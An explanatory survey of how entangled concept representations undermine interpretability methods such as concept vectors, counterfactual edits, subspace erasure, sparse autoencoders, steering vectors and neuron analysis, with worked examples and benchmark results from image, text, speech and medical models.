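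*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) challenges the idea of benign leakage, although Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author. It proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when the user can change each concept separately and the extra part supplies almost everything that the listed concepts lack.

For example, suppose a model predicts whether a person is older, and its age value is wrong in 10% of photographs. An extra unit switches on in exactly those photographs, and the second part of the model has learned to reverse the age value when this unit is on. The model's answers are then always right, and both conditions hold. If a user corrects every age value, the unit still switches on in those photographs, so the second part reverses the corrected values and the model gets the same 10% wrong.

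People also seldom correct every concept, because there may be hundreds. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With the training that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, correcting all the concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91% of the orders, the error was higher at some point than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for corrections that increase the error lowered this to 51% and hardly affected accuracy. The increases were small when averaged over all photographs, but may have been large for individual ones.

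Verghese and colleagues point out that partial corrections can do harm even if the concept list is complete. If bone spurs and narrowed joints nearly always occur together in the training data, a radiologist who corrects only the bone spur may give the second part of the model a combination it was rarely trained on. Rounding the scores would not prevent this. Designers would have to train the model on such combinations, as the added penalty does, or prompt the radiologist to check the related concept.

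Leakage within a concept's own score is harmful for such corrections, because the user cannot change the concept without erasing or altering something else. Leakage in separate units can be acceptable for someone who wants better answers, provided the designer has tested the model with a few corrections at a time as well as with all of them. Success in that test is still weak evidence about the concepts themselves. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats a drop in accuracy after corrections as a sure sign of leakage, but says that an improvement does not rule it out.

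## Tests with edited faces and rewritten texts

Experimenters can also test an explanation without looking inside the model. They change one concept in an input, keep the rest the same, and compare the change in the model's output with the change the explanation predicts. If an explanation gives age a positive effect, but making applicants older while changing nothing else leaves their scores the same, the explanation is wrong. The change in output is the causal concept effect defined earlier, so the test also depends on which other features should stay fixed.

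Passing the test shows that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour, but not that its vector encodes only the concept of interest. If a model adds up age and eyeglasses, the vector (1, 0), which encodes only age, and the vector (1, 0.8), which also encodes eyeglasses, both correctly give age a positive effect. The test's reliability also depends on how well the edit changes a single concept, and much of the research is about making such edits.

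### Bars, bathrooms and blond hair

Goyal and colleagues began with images they could edit exactly. Each image showed one red or green bar, and a small network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. To find the true effect of colour, they redrew every test image in the other colour and averaged the change in the network's output. They did the same for photographs of bathrooms and showers by pasting in a cut-out object at a fixed size and position.

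They compared the true effects with three estimates. The simplest was the average output for images with the feature minus the average for images without it. The second was the TCAV score. For the third, they trained a variational autoencoder, an image generator that received labels for the class and the feature. They used it to produce pairs of images from the same random values, with only the feature's label switched.

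| Feature and how often it occurs in each class | True effect | Generator | Difference in averages | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red: 60% of horizontal bars, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red: 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object: 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object: 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Blond hair: 60% of women, 40% of men | 0.05 (estimate) | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
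| Blond hair: 99% and 1% | 0.52 (estimate) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The difference in averages partly reflects the data rather than the network. If a network always recognised the bar's direction and ignored its colour, its average output for "horizontal" would be 0.6 for red bars and 0.4 for green ones. Goyal and colleagues found almost exactly this difference of 0.2 in the first row.

TCAV scores are shares of images, so their size can't be compared with the values in the other columns. They also did not track the true effects well. In another run, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical ones were red. The network still ignored colour, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1. Across the bar and bathroom tests, TCAV scores of 0.94 or more occurred with true effects from 0 to 0.69.

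The generator's estimates were close, but a variant that edited existing images was less accurate. Its estimated effect was 0.30 instead of 0.58 for the bars and 0.35 instead of 0.69 for the bathrooms. The results for blond hair, for a network that classifies celebrity portraits by gender, are weaker evidence because nobody could redraw the hair exactly. The reference values come from a second image generator, StarGAN. If both generators changed something else along with the hair, their estimates would agree but both be wrong.

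### Generators that learn the correlation

A generator trained on photographs in which concepts are correlated can reproduce the correlation in the test images. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator might add cars to a street when the experimenter requests only bicycles. Similarly, a generator asked to make a face older might also add eyeglasses, or make the face look more masculine if most of the older people in its training photographs are men.

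The age-and-eyeglasses collection shows how large the error can be. A generator with a label for age but none for eyeglasses will draw glasses on 90% of the older faces and 10% of the younger ones, as in its training photographs. A model that outputs +1 for glasses and −1 for no glasses will then average 0.8 on the older faces and −0.8 on the younger ones. The measured effect of age is 1.6, although the model ignores age. The difference in averages in the original photographs is also 1.6, so the generator's estimate is no better here than a plain correlation.

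In the experiments in the table, the feature was correlated with the class, but the generator had labels for both, so it had the information it needed to separate them. An auditor rarely has labels for everything correlated with age.

Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for a generator and tried them on coloured handwritten digits. Changing the digit should have a large effect on the output, and it did (0.152, where the maximum is 0.2). Changing a meaningless, randomly assigned label should have almost no effect, and the effect was 0.003. They stress that a generator can pass both and still give wrong estimates. For example, one that always added glasses to older faces would probably pass, because neither check involves two correlated concepts.

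Bjøru and colleagues used StarGAN to edit the portraits for their classifiers of age and attractiveness. Their causal graph, which treats age and gender as independent, determines which labels change when an older face is requested, but not how the generator changes the image. Gender had its own label, so training encouraged the generator to preserve it, but features without labels could still change with age. They also point out that they trained the classifiers and the generator on the same portraits. Both may have learned the same false association, and the test would then hide a kind of fault that auditors particularly want to find.

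In this study, turning the hair grey changed the classifier's judgement from young to old for 32% of people, while adding glasses did so for only 0.2%. Grey hair changed the judgement for 58% of men and 18% of women. The classifier may treat grey hair differently in men and women, or the generator may draw it more convincingly on men. In the causal model fitted to the portraits, older men have grey hair three times as often as older women, so the generator had more examples of grey-haired men to learn from. Bjøru and colleagues checked the edits only by looking at them, which cannot show which explanation is correct.

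The generator also had only two settings for age, so someone who is nearly old comes out looking younger when redrawn with the setting "young". An experimenter who meant to change only the nose could then mistake the effect of a younger face for the effect of the nose. The experimenter should be able to remove most of this error by comparing the edited portrait with one that the generator redrew without changing any concept, rather than with the original.

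For arched eyebrows, the edits and TCAV gave nearly opposite results. Among men whom the second classifier judged unattractive, removing arched eyebrows changed the judgement for 21% of those who had them, while adding them changed it for 0.3% of those who did not. According to TCAV, removing them should help only 1% of the first group, and adding them should help 98% of the second. The figures for adding are compatible, because a small rise in the output need not change the judgement, but those for removing are harder to reconcile. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV vector encodes correlated concepts. This is plausible, but the edit may also have changed more than the eyebrows.

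### Concepts found by the generator

These methods require a list of concepts. In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a generator that finds its own concepts. The generator has several settings, and turning up any of them must raise the output of the classifier under study. A second network compares the pictures before and after a change and predicts which setting changed. Training penalises the generator when the prediction is wrong, so the settings come to change the picture in different ways.

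One test used a smile classifier trained on portraits in which everyone who smiled had either blond hair or a fringe and nobody else had either. Of the generator's two settings, one mainly turned the hair blond, and the other tended to add a fringe without changing the hair colour. A second classifier, trained afterwards, could identify the setting from the pictures 95% of the time, compared with 19% for the closest rival method, whose two settings made the same change. With computer-generated skin lesions, the method also showed that a melanoma classifier relied on surgical markings, which were more common in the melanoma images.

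A classifier could easily tell two settings apart even if both mixed concepts, for example if one added age with some glasses and the other added glasses with some age. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not test whether people found the settings meaningful, and they do not guarantee that the method finds every bias. The method is most useful for suggesting concepts that an auditor had not thought of, which then need a separate test.

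### People who rate the edited faces

Researchers can check an edit by asking people what changed. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) describes grids of generated faces in which attributes such as hair length and skin tone vary step by step. People rated the faces, and the researchers compared the errors of two gender classifiers with these ratings instead of relying on the generator's settings. The grids were much better balanced across important attributes than ordinary collections of face photographs.

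Experimenters can use ratings to correct for unintended changes in an edit. Suppose an experimenter makes 100 younger people without glasses look older, and the generator adds glasses to 30 of them. The output of the model that depends only on glasses rises by 2 for those 30 and doesn't change for the rest, so age appears to have an average effect of 0.6. If raters note who has glasses, the experimenter can use only the other 70 pairs and will correctly find that age has no effect. This works only for attributes that the raters were asked about. The remaining 70 faces may also differ from the other 30, for example if the generator added glasses mainly to the faces that it aged the most.

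Rating faces takes a lot of work. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used 100 sets of six generated faces, one for each combination of two genders and three races, and varied their pose, lighting, expression and age. People also judged whether two pictures still showed the same person, since an edit can make a face look like someone else. The final dataset had 48,000 pairs of faces and more than 500,000 human judgements. The three face recognition models tested were more sensitive to pose and expression than to age and lighting.

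### Restaurant reviews rewritten by hand

With text, people can make the edits themselves. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had 183 people rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each rewrite was meant to make the food, service, ambiance or noise level good, bad or unmentioned, and leave everything else unchanged. This brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it a star rating.

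Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by an average of 1.84 stars, and changing the service raised them by 0.98. The ratings predicted by BERT, a language model trained on the reviews, rose by 1.90 stars for food and 1.42 for service, so BERT gave service more weight than people did.

Abraham and colleagues then tested how well seven explanation methods predicted the change in BERT's output for each rewrite. In the table, lower numbers are better. A direction error of 0 means the predicted and actual changes point the same way, and 1 means they are unrelated.

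| Method | How it estimates the change | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Uses the output for another review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the output from all four aspects by regression | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Repeatedly erases the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Difference in averages | Compares reviews with and without the concept | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
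| CausaLM | Retrains the model to lose the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Takes the derivative along the concept vector | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit among the concept vectors | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | Subtracts two random outputs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Matching was meant as a simple baseline, but few methods beat it on any measure. Matching and S-Learner account for all four aspects, so they can change the food while holding the service fixed. INLP's good result for direction did not hold for GPT-2, another language model, where its direction error was 1.00.

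The comparison put TCAV at a disadvantage. Abraham and colleagues note that TCAV, unlike matching, had no information about whether the aspect was getting better or worse. If a method predicts the same change in both cases, any agreement with the true change in one case is cancelled by disagreement in the other. Its average direction error will be 1 if both cases are equally common, even with a perfectly clean vector. The poor result therefore does not show that the vectors were entangled.

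The labels provide a check on the edits, and in 99% of cases most labellers agreed that the rewrite had achieved its goal. The researchers also compared only texts whose labels differed for a single aspect. But the labels cover just four aspects, and a rewrite can change something else. One editor replaced a complaint that a place was a hotel restaurant with a complaint that it was extremely loud. The edit added noise but also removed the complaint about the hotel, and the rating fell from three stars to one. Another review had two rewrites, one meant to make the ambiance bad and one meant to leave it unmentioned. They differ by one word, "hated" or "loved", in a sentence about the whole afternoon, and their ratings were one star and five.

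Two editors can also carry out the same instruction differently. For 176 edits, Abraham and colleagues had two versions of the same review, written with the same goal. Most pairs received ratings within one star of each other. That is reassuring for averages over thousands of reviews, but changing the service from bad to good also shifts the rating by about one star on average, so a single pair is weak evidence.

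Editors earned 25 cents per rewrite, or about $3,200 in total. The star ratings cost roughly another $2,600, and the aspect labels were extra. These sums are modest because restaurant reviews are short and anyone can judge them. Rewriting medical notes would take longer and require people who know which symptoms can occur together.

### Rewrites that follow a causal graph

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced the human editors with a simulated world. They argue that human rewrites are an imperfect reference because editing a text differs from repeating the process that produced it.

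1. Draw a causal graph of the concepts and give each concept a formula that includes a random term.
2. Calculate the concepts' values and have a language model, GPT-4o, write a text that expresses them, using a given persona and template.
3. Change one concept, keep all the random terms, and recalculate the concepts that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same persona and template, and without any randomness in its choice of words.

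One dataset consists of interviews with nurses, and the model predicts whether each nurse will experience violence at work. In one example, a male nurse's department is 0.5 + 0.4 plus a random term, rounded to a whole number, where 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. If the random term is 0.8, the result is 1.7, which puts him in psychiatry. Changing the nurse to a woman removes the 0.5 but keeps the random term, so the result is 1.2 and she is in intensive care in the new interview. The test therefore measures the total effect of gender, including its effect through the department.

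The other two datasets are forum posts about symptoms and personal statements by job applicants. Altogether, the datasets contain about 3,200 pairs of texts, and each graph has at least eight concepts. Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five language models. They measured the error in each method's predicted effects and how often the method correctly ordered the effects of two changes. Guessing would get the order right about half the time.

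Matching again did best. The most accurate version, which uses a language model trained on the same task to find similar texts, had an average error of 0.34 and ordered 74% of effects correctly. Its error was 0.16 for the model most similar to the one used for matching, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. LEACE, tested only on the symptom posts, had an error of 0.65 and ordered 46% of effects correctly. The benchmark has no results for models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

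Rewrites by a language model had been the most accurate method on the restaurant reviews, but here they had an error of 0.55 and ordered only 49% of effects correctly. Toker and colleagues conclude that the earlier success came from imitating human editors. The new test also disadvantages these rewrites, because the model has to predict how a change in gender affects the department in an invented world. On the personal statements, telling the model to keep all other concepts fixed gave slightly better results than letting dependent concepts change, although Toker and colleagues let them change in their main tests. An edit that leaves the department unchanged may be better for measuring the direct effect of a concept.

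Thirteen people checked samples of the simulated texts and found 94% of the intended concept values, but only 85% in the personal statements. They also rated how plausibly each pair could come from the same person in two parallel worlds, with an average of 4.4 out of 5. These checks do not rule out unintended changes. For example, if GPT-4o writes female nurses' texts in a warmer tone, the benchmark will count the effect of that tone as an effect of gender, and the pair will still seem plausible.

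Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o responded less to race, gender and age than models trained on the simulated data, and suggest that its developers trained it to do so. But in the interviews with nurses, it responded to race more strongly than any of the other four models. It also responded less to some symptoms than most of the trained models did, so its weaker responses to race, gender and age may be partly because it never learned the rules of the simulated worlds.

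The same approach can test the explanations that language models give for their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a method that alters questions to estimate which concepts influence a model's answers, then compares the results with the influences that the model's explanations imply. The method does not require a concept vector, but each alteration must change only the intended concept.

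## Separating concepts inside language and speech models

Rewriting a text can show how strongly a model responds to a concept, but not whether the model represents that concept separately from others. To test this, researchers look for a part of the activations that encodes the concept and check what else it encodes. In language and speech, some concepts are strongly correlated, as a person's profession and gender often are, while others are almost independent, such as a single speech sound and the speaker's identity.

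### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues applied their four measures, which compare what classifiers can predict from activations inside and outside a concept's subspace, to short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. BERT, a language model from 2018, turned each biography into one list of activations. The researchers estimated the subspaces from one set of biographies, trained the classifiers on a second set and measured accuracy on a third. The table compares accuracies for logistic regression, whose weights best separate the labels, and LEACE, the erasure formula.

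| Subspace | Gender, inside | Gender, outside | Profession, inside | Profession, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 30.0% | 74.5% |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 30.0% | 73.5% |
| Profession, logistic regression | 86.5% | 99.2% | 77.7% | 63.8% |
| Profession, LEACE | 73.4% | 84.9% | 76.0% | 30.0% |

Classifiers using all the activations together got 99.1% of genders and 74.7% of professions right. Always guessing the most common label would get 53.5% and 30.0% right, respectively.

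Both methods found a gender direction that was as informative about gender as the whole representation. But when Naowarat and colleagues removed the direction found by logistic regression, a new classifier still identified gender 98.7% of the time. BERT therefore stores gender redundantly, and they conclude that a concept may not have a unique subspace. This casts doubt on earlier studies that used a classifier's weights to describe a concept's geometry, because an equally informative subspace might have a different geometry.

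The difference between classifier weights and patterns explains these results. A classifier needs only one good combination of activations, and removing it leaves others whose averages still differ between women and men. LEACE detects the concept as a classifier would but removes it along the pattern CAV, so the averages no longer differ. The other methods' results fit this explanation. Linear discriminant analysis, another classifier, gave the same accuracies as LEACE inside the subspaces, and a method based only on covariance gave almost the same ones outside them.

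The subspaces for profession also carry information about gender. Some of this is unavoidable, because the share of women differs between professions. But gender can be predicted more accurately from the logistic-regression subspace (86.5%) than from the LEACE one (73.4%), even though the two are about equally informative about profession, so the logistic-regression subspace probably also contains gender information unrelated to profession. Erasing profession with LEACE reduced the accuracy for profession to chance, but also lowered the accuracy for gender from 99.1% to 84.9%. Removing the logistic-regression subspace left gender intact, but a classifier could still predict profession with 63.8% accuracy.

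Further training can make a concept harder to erase. Naowarat and colleagues repeated the test on versions of BERT that had been trained further to predict professions. In these versions, 28 random directions were enough to identify professions as accurately as all the activations (84.1%). After erasure with LEACE, classifiers still identified gender 68.5% of the time and profession 38.0% of the time, compared with 58.6% and 30.0% without the further training.

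### Speech sounds and speakers

Naowarat and colleagues studied HuBERT, a speech model that learns from recordings without transcripts. They took activations from its eleventh layer as it processed recordings of people reading aloud, and labelled each short frame with the speaker and with one of 39 phones, which are basic speech sounds. Classifiers identified 87.8% of phones and 79.9% of speakers from the full activations, compared with 82.6% of phones and only 5.7% of speakers from LEACE's phone subspace. Erasing that subspace lowered the accuracy for speakers by about one percentage point, and erasing the speaker subspace hardly affected the accuracy for phones.

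This separation is impressive, but the two concepts are almost uncorrelated because all the readers use the same speech sounds. The result is therefore weak evidence that correlated concepts, such as age and eyeglasses, can be separated.

Speaker identity was much harder to confine to a subspace. Classifiers identified 48.9% of speakers from its 40-dimensional subspace and 54.4% from the rest of the layer. LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, and earlier studies often trained their classifiers on those same data. Naowarat and colleagues instead estimated the subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 people, trained the classifiers on 70% of the frames from 40 other people, and tested them on the remaining 30%. Even for phones, which were the same 39 in all three sets, accuracy outside the subspace was 29.6%, compared with 7.8% for guessing.

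When they estimated the speaker subspace from the same recordings they used to train the classifiers, accuracy outside the subspace fell to 2.7%, no better than guessing. The test frames were still new, so LEACE can erase a speaker's identity from new frames if that speaker was in its fitting data, but it does much worse with new speakers. A company that wanted to remove identities from recordings of its customers would mostly be dealing with new speakers.

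Fitting the subspace to 1,172 speakers helped, but containing their identity still took far more than 40 of the layer's 768 dimensions.

| Dimensions of speaker subspace | Speakers, inside | Speakers, outside | Phones, inside | Phones, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 11.0% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 87.4% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 39.5% | 86.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 69.8% | 82.9% |
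| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 86.1% | 63.4% |

With 500 dimensions, little speaker information remains outside the subspace, but classifiers can now identify most phones from the subspace itself. This is almost unavoidable in a subspace this large, because HuBERT spreads phone information so widely that classifiers identified 57.7% of phones from just 40 random directions. Using earlier layers did not help, because they had more speaker information both inside and outside the subspace.

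### Swapping one attribute of a city

The classifiers in these tests may detect information that the model never uses. RAVEL, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues described earlier, instead swaps activations between entities such as Paris and Tokyo. Its score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The table gives the overall scores for entities and prompts they had not used to find the features.

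| Method | How it finds the feature | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Swaps all the activations | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | Finds the directions of greatest variance, then selects some with labels | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learns features without labels, then selects some with labels | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Finds the subspace whose removal most hinders a classifier | 48.8% | 50.9% |
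| Binary masking | Selects individual activations by training on swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task binary masking | Also trains on attributes that should not change | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Finds a subspace by training on swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | Also trains on attributes that should not change | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An edit that did nothing would score about 50%. Only DAS and the two multi-task methods beat that score in both tests. Multi-task DAS used a subspace of about 4% of the dimensions.

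With ordinary DAS, swapping a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task training prevented most such side effects, but none of the five supervised methods could fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Country and language are correlated in the world, which may explain the first pair. Correlation is a less convincing explanation for latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues included as a weakly correlated pair. Both are numbers in the same format, and the model may produce them in a similar way.

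More recent models show the same difficulty. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, tried to change the type a model assigns to a subject. Giving Amsterdam the type value from Australia should turn it from a city into a country, but the model should still place it in the Netherlands. In Qwen3-8B, a language model from 2025, multi-task DAS changed 53% of the target answers as intended and preserved 66% of the others, for an overall score of 59%. Editing four neighbouring layers together raised the best score to 67%. The edits worked better for airports and currencies than for food and bodies of water. As in RAVEL, a perfect score may be impossible because some answers depend on others, since a country called Amsterdam, for example, could not also be a city in the Netherlands.

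### Features found without labels

Sparse autoencoders separated concepts poorly in two tests, even though they are trained without labelled examples and so might avoid the correlations such examples contain. A sparse autoencoder learns to convert activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and to reconstruct the activations from those features. In RAVEL, the autoencoders had 16,384 features for 4,096 activations, and their overall scores were slightly worse than doing nothing. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, an autoencoder changed 47% of the target answers as intended but preserved only 35% of the others.

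These results may make the features look more entangled than they are. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so inserting the reconstruction can change the model's answers even if each feature encodes only one concept. Neither test varied how often two attributes occur together, so neither shows how much of the failure comes from correlation between attributes.

In both studies, the researchers chose the features for an attribute by training a classifier on labelled examples, and such a classifier can still pick features for anything correlated with the attribute. The autoencoder can also merge correlated concepts during its own training, which uses no labels.

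For example, suppose one unit is 1 for older people and 0 for younger people, and another is 1 for people with glasses and 0 for people without. As before, older people with glasses and younger people without each make up 45% of the photographs, and the other two groups 5% each. An autoencoder with three features can reconstruct every photograph perfectly with one feature for age and another for glasses. It can also do so with one feature for older people with glasses, one for older people without and one for younger people with glasses.

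In both studies, training penalised the sum of the feature values. If each feature's direction has length 1, the average penalty is 1 for the clean features and 0.74 for the merged ones. The penalty is lower for the merged features because an older person with glasses needs a single value of 1.41 along the direction (1, 1) instead of two values of 1. If age and glasses were uncorrelated, the merged features' penalty would be 0.85, which is still below 1, so correlation strengthens an existing incentive to merge the features.

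An analyst who wanted the best predictor of age would choose the feature for older people with glasses, which gives the right answer for 95% of photographs. Its direction, (1, 1), mixes age and glasses even more than the pattern CAV, (1, 0.8). The feature for older people without glasses has the clean direction, (1, 0), but it is inactive for 90% of older people, so it looks like a poor predictor of age. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. Zhang and colleagues mention it among the phenomena that make features harder to interpret.

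### Steering vectors with side effects

Adding a concept vector to a language model's activations while it generates text can also steer the model's behaviour. If the vector mixes concepts, the change in behaviour may mix them too. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that steering with a "happiness" vector could make a model comply with harmful requests, and that steering along a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias.

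Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, measured such side effects along two axes that sociologists use to summarise the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression. They had a language model draft dilemmas and kept 600, each with two options that express opposite values. One dilemma is whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Each steering vector was the average difference between the activations for the two options, with the situation held fixed.

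In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the unintended movement along the other axis was on average 0.72 to 0.81 times as large as the intended movement. Countries' positions on the two axes have a correlation of 0.474, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this relationship. But if both axes have the same spread, a country one unit higher on one axis is on average only 0.474 units higher on the other, so the correlation alone would predict a smaller effect. This comparison is rough because the ratio depends on the axes' units and counts unintended movement in either direction.

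Combining the vector with a prompt describing a person from a particular country reduced the ratio from 0.72 to 0.53 for Llama, but only from 0.77 to 0.73 for Gemma and from 0.81 to 0.74 for Qwen. The coupling also appeared with prompts alone, so a badly fitted vector cannot fully explain it. The axes may also overlap in meaning. Accepting homosexuality counts as self-expression and accepting abortion as secular-rational, but a model could reasonably represent both as part of one liberal outlook.

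Hiramatsu and colleagues try to split a steering vector into purer parts. Their method has four steps.

1. Match each activation from texts with the desired property to the most similar activation from texts without it, and subtract the second from the first.
2. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences.
3. Steer the model along each direction that the autoencoder finds, and have a language model describe how the responses change.
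4. Have several language models discard directions that are irrelevant, poorly described or redundant.

In a vector for unsafe responses, the method found components related to refusing requests. Removing these produced targeted changes in the model's behaviour, which is better evidence than the descriptions alone. But the fourth step keeps only directions that seem distinct, so the differences among those that remain are partly a result of the selection. The autoencoder's penalty also favours the same merging of features that occur together. If nearly all the unsafe responses were also rude, using one direction for both could reduce the penalty. Hiramatsu and colleagues use "disentanglement" to mean a separation into consistent, interpretable features, not in the stricter sense of research on generative factors.

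Different vectors can also steer a model towards the same behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Conversely, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt trained the vector specifically to do this, so ordinary concept vectors may behave more simply. But the result shows that the effect of a tiny step, which TCAV measures, may not predict the effect of a large one.

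### Neurons with related meanings

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Several studies in 2026 found that neurons are much easier to interpret than this account suggests. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do.

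Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it contributed the name "John", which is part of both answers.

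These findings concern unrelated concepts, whereas entanglement usually involves related ones. In Cammarata's examples, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata reasonably describes such neurons as having one main function with related offshoots. But someone who labelled the first neuron "Trump" and measured its influence on an output could mistake an effect of the hats for an effect of Trump, just as using the age CAV led to the effect of eyeglasses being attributed to age. Cammarata argues that neurons typically develop by extending to related things, so this kind of sharing should be common.

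Accurate descriptions of neurons do not rule out entanglement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model could use them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which would rarely mention a closely related concept. A test for entanglement would, for example, compare passages about Trump with passages about MAGA hats that do not mention him.

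Even if no neuron mixes unrelated features, a concept vector is also not guaranteed to encode only its concept. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from layer to layer. The steering vectors and the subspaces in RAVEL are directions in this stream. Linsefors argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that a typical language model compresses many features into the residual stream using almost perpendicular directions, but that its neurons do not share unrelated features in this way. If that is right, a vector in the residual stream can encode other features along with the intended concept.

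Neurons can replace concept vectors for some purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons selected without training on labelled examples could steer models about as well as trained methods. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can also use features that merely tend to accompany harmful text, so the neurons' lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that they represent harm less cleanly.

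## Audits of medical image models

Photographs of skin lesions often include signs that a doctor was suspicious, such as a ruler beside a mole or an ink mark where a biopsy will be taken. A network trained on these photographs can learn to recognise the rulers and ink instead of the disease, and it may then fail on patients whom no doctor has examined yet. An auditor needs to know how much the network relies on these signs and how much on the features that dermatologists look for. If the representations of the two are entangled, the auditor can mistake a faulty network for a medically sensible one, or a sound network for a faulty one.

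### Clinical features in a melanoma classifier

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, used CAVs to correct skin-cancer networks. They clustered heat maps of what a network relied on and found that it often predicted melanoma from dark corners, hairs or air pockets. They then fitted CAVs for these artefacts and for 12 clinical features, and retrained the network to predict from images' scores on these CAVs, penalising it for relying on a chosen artefact. In one test, every training image of melanoma had dark corners. On test images without this pattern, the corrected network recognised 85% of melanomas, compared with 23% for an ordinary network.

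Yan and colleagues also report that the corrected network relied on meaningful clinical concepts. Nicolson and colleagues examined whether vectors of this kind can support such a claim. The original dataset is not public, so they trained a similar network on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion images. Given a random pair of one melanoma and one other lesion, the network ranked the melanoma higher 91% of the time. They took labels for the 12 clinical concepts from a collection in which experts had marked features such as streaks as regular, irregular or absent. They labelled three artefacts themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. For each concept, they used 70 images and fitted 30 vectors, each with different random negative examples.

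The classifiers for clinical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate when the negatives were random images (guessing gives 50%). Accuracy rose to the 60 to 75% mentioned earlier when the negatives were images without the concept, still well below the 80 to 90% for the artefacts.

These "absent" negatives probably explain the resemblance noted earlier between the vectors for regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels). Their cosine similarity was 0.11, while "regular" had a similarity of zero or less with every other concept. Even a value this small can reflect a large shared component. Suppose that the presence of vessels moves the activations in one direction, and that regular and irregular vessels differ only along a perpendicular one. If two pattern CAVs then had a cosine of 0.11, more than half of their squared length would come from the presence of vessels. If a network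 predicted melanoma whenever it detected vessels of any kind, both concepts would get a TCAV score of 1. A vector fitted directly between regular and irregular examples would not contain the shared component.

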